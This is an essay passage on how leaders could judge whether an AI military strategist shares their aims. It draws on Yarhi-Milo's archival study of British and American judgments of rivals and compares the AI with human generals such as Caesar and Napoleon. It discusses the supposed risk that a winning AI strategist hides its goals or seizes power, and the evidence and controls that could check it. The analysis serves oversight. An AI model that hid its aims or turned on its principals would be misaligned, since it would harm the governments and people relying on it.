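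Officials often disagree about what a costly act shows. Yarhi-Milo's *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013) uses more than 30,000 archival documents to examine what evidence British officials relied on to judge Nazi Germany in the 1930s, and what evidence the Carter and second Reagan administrations relied on to judge the Soviet Union. It doesn't assess whether their judgments were right. Political leaders relied heavily on their prior beliefs and personal impressions. When the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, President Carter drastically changed his view of its intentions, but his secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, still thought the Soviets were merely opportunistic. Reagan's defense secretary, Caspar Weinberger, didn't revise his view of Soviet aims even after Mikhail Gorbachev made very costly concessions.

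Leaders also gave weight to private conversations, including the other side's tone of voice and manner. Neville Chamberlain and his colleagues repeatedly referred to Hitler's private assurances, which Hitler could give whether or not he meant them. Personal impressions could be even less reliable with an AI strategist, since a language model can easily adopt almost any manner. But such impressions aren't always misleading. Meeting Gorbachev helped persuade Reagan to take the Soviet leader's concessions seriously.

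The intelligence services preferred to judge intentions by counting weapons. The British chiefs of staff generally took Germany's readiness for war as a guide to whether it would risk one. In April 1938, they estimated that Germany wouldn't be ready before January 1942, but the war began in September 1939. Leaders who judge their strategist by its victories are also using a measure of what it can do as a measure of what it wants. Yarhi-Milo also found circular reasoning in American intelligence reports. Analysts assumed certain Soviet intentions when they estimated Soviet capabilities, then used those estimates to predict intentions. The leaders judge the strategist's orders by whether the army wins, so they would make the same mistake if they inferred its aims from how good those orders are.

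Giving up on motives altogether would be an overreaction. O'Mahoney, a scholar of international relations, accepts that we can't observe other people's reasons as we do our own, but argues that if we are too skeptical about evidence of those reasons, we understand less about why people act.

### Don't leaders trust human generals on the same evidence?

A defender of the AI strategist might call this standard unfair. Governments give armies to human generals who have won battles, and nobody can prove what a general really wants either. On this view, thirty victories should be enough for a machine if they are enough for a human.

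A government that appoints a general knows much more than the general's victories. It has usually watched the officer for decades, in peacetime and in junior posts, often when the officer had little to gain by seeming loyal. The general grew up among the people the army protects, may have a family there, and will grow old and retire. These facts make some objectives much more probable than others, even before the first battle. The assumptions people make when interpreting each other's behavior also fit a general better than an AI system.

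Governments also have experience with many earlier generals. If 2 of a country's 200 generals have tried to seize power, it can start from a rate of about 1 percent. Nobody has a comparable figure for AI strategists, and victories can't provide one because winning is useful for many different aims. Other officers can also review a human general's decisions as near equals, so they are at less of a disadvantage than people judging an AI strategist.

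Leaders can get some kinds of evidence about an AI strategist that they can't get about a human general. They can run copies of it through thousands of situations, and its developers can examine its training data and internal activations. This evidence might eventually give leaders good reasons to trust the strategist, even though they don't share a background with it.

Victories haven't been a reliable guide to the loyalty of human generals either. Julius Caesar conquered Gaul for Rome and then led his army against the Roman government. Napoleon won a series of battles for the French Republic before he overthrew its government in 1799. Many governments divide commands, rotate officers and keep control of pay and supplies so that they don't have to rely on a winning general's loyalty.
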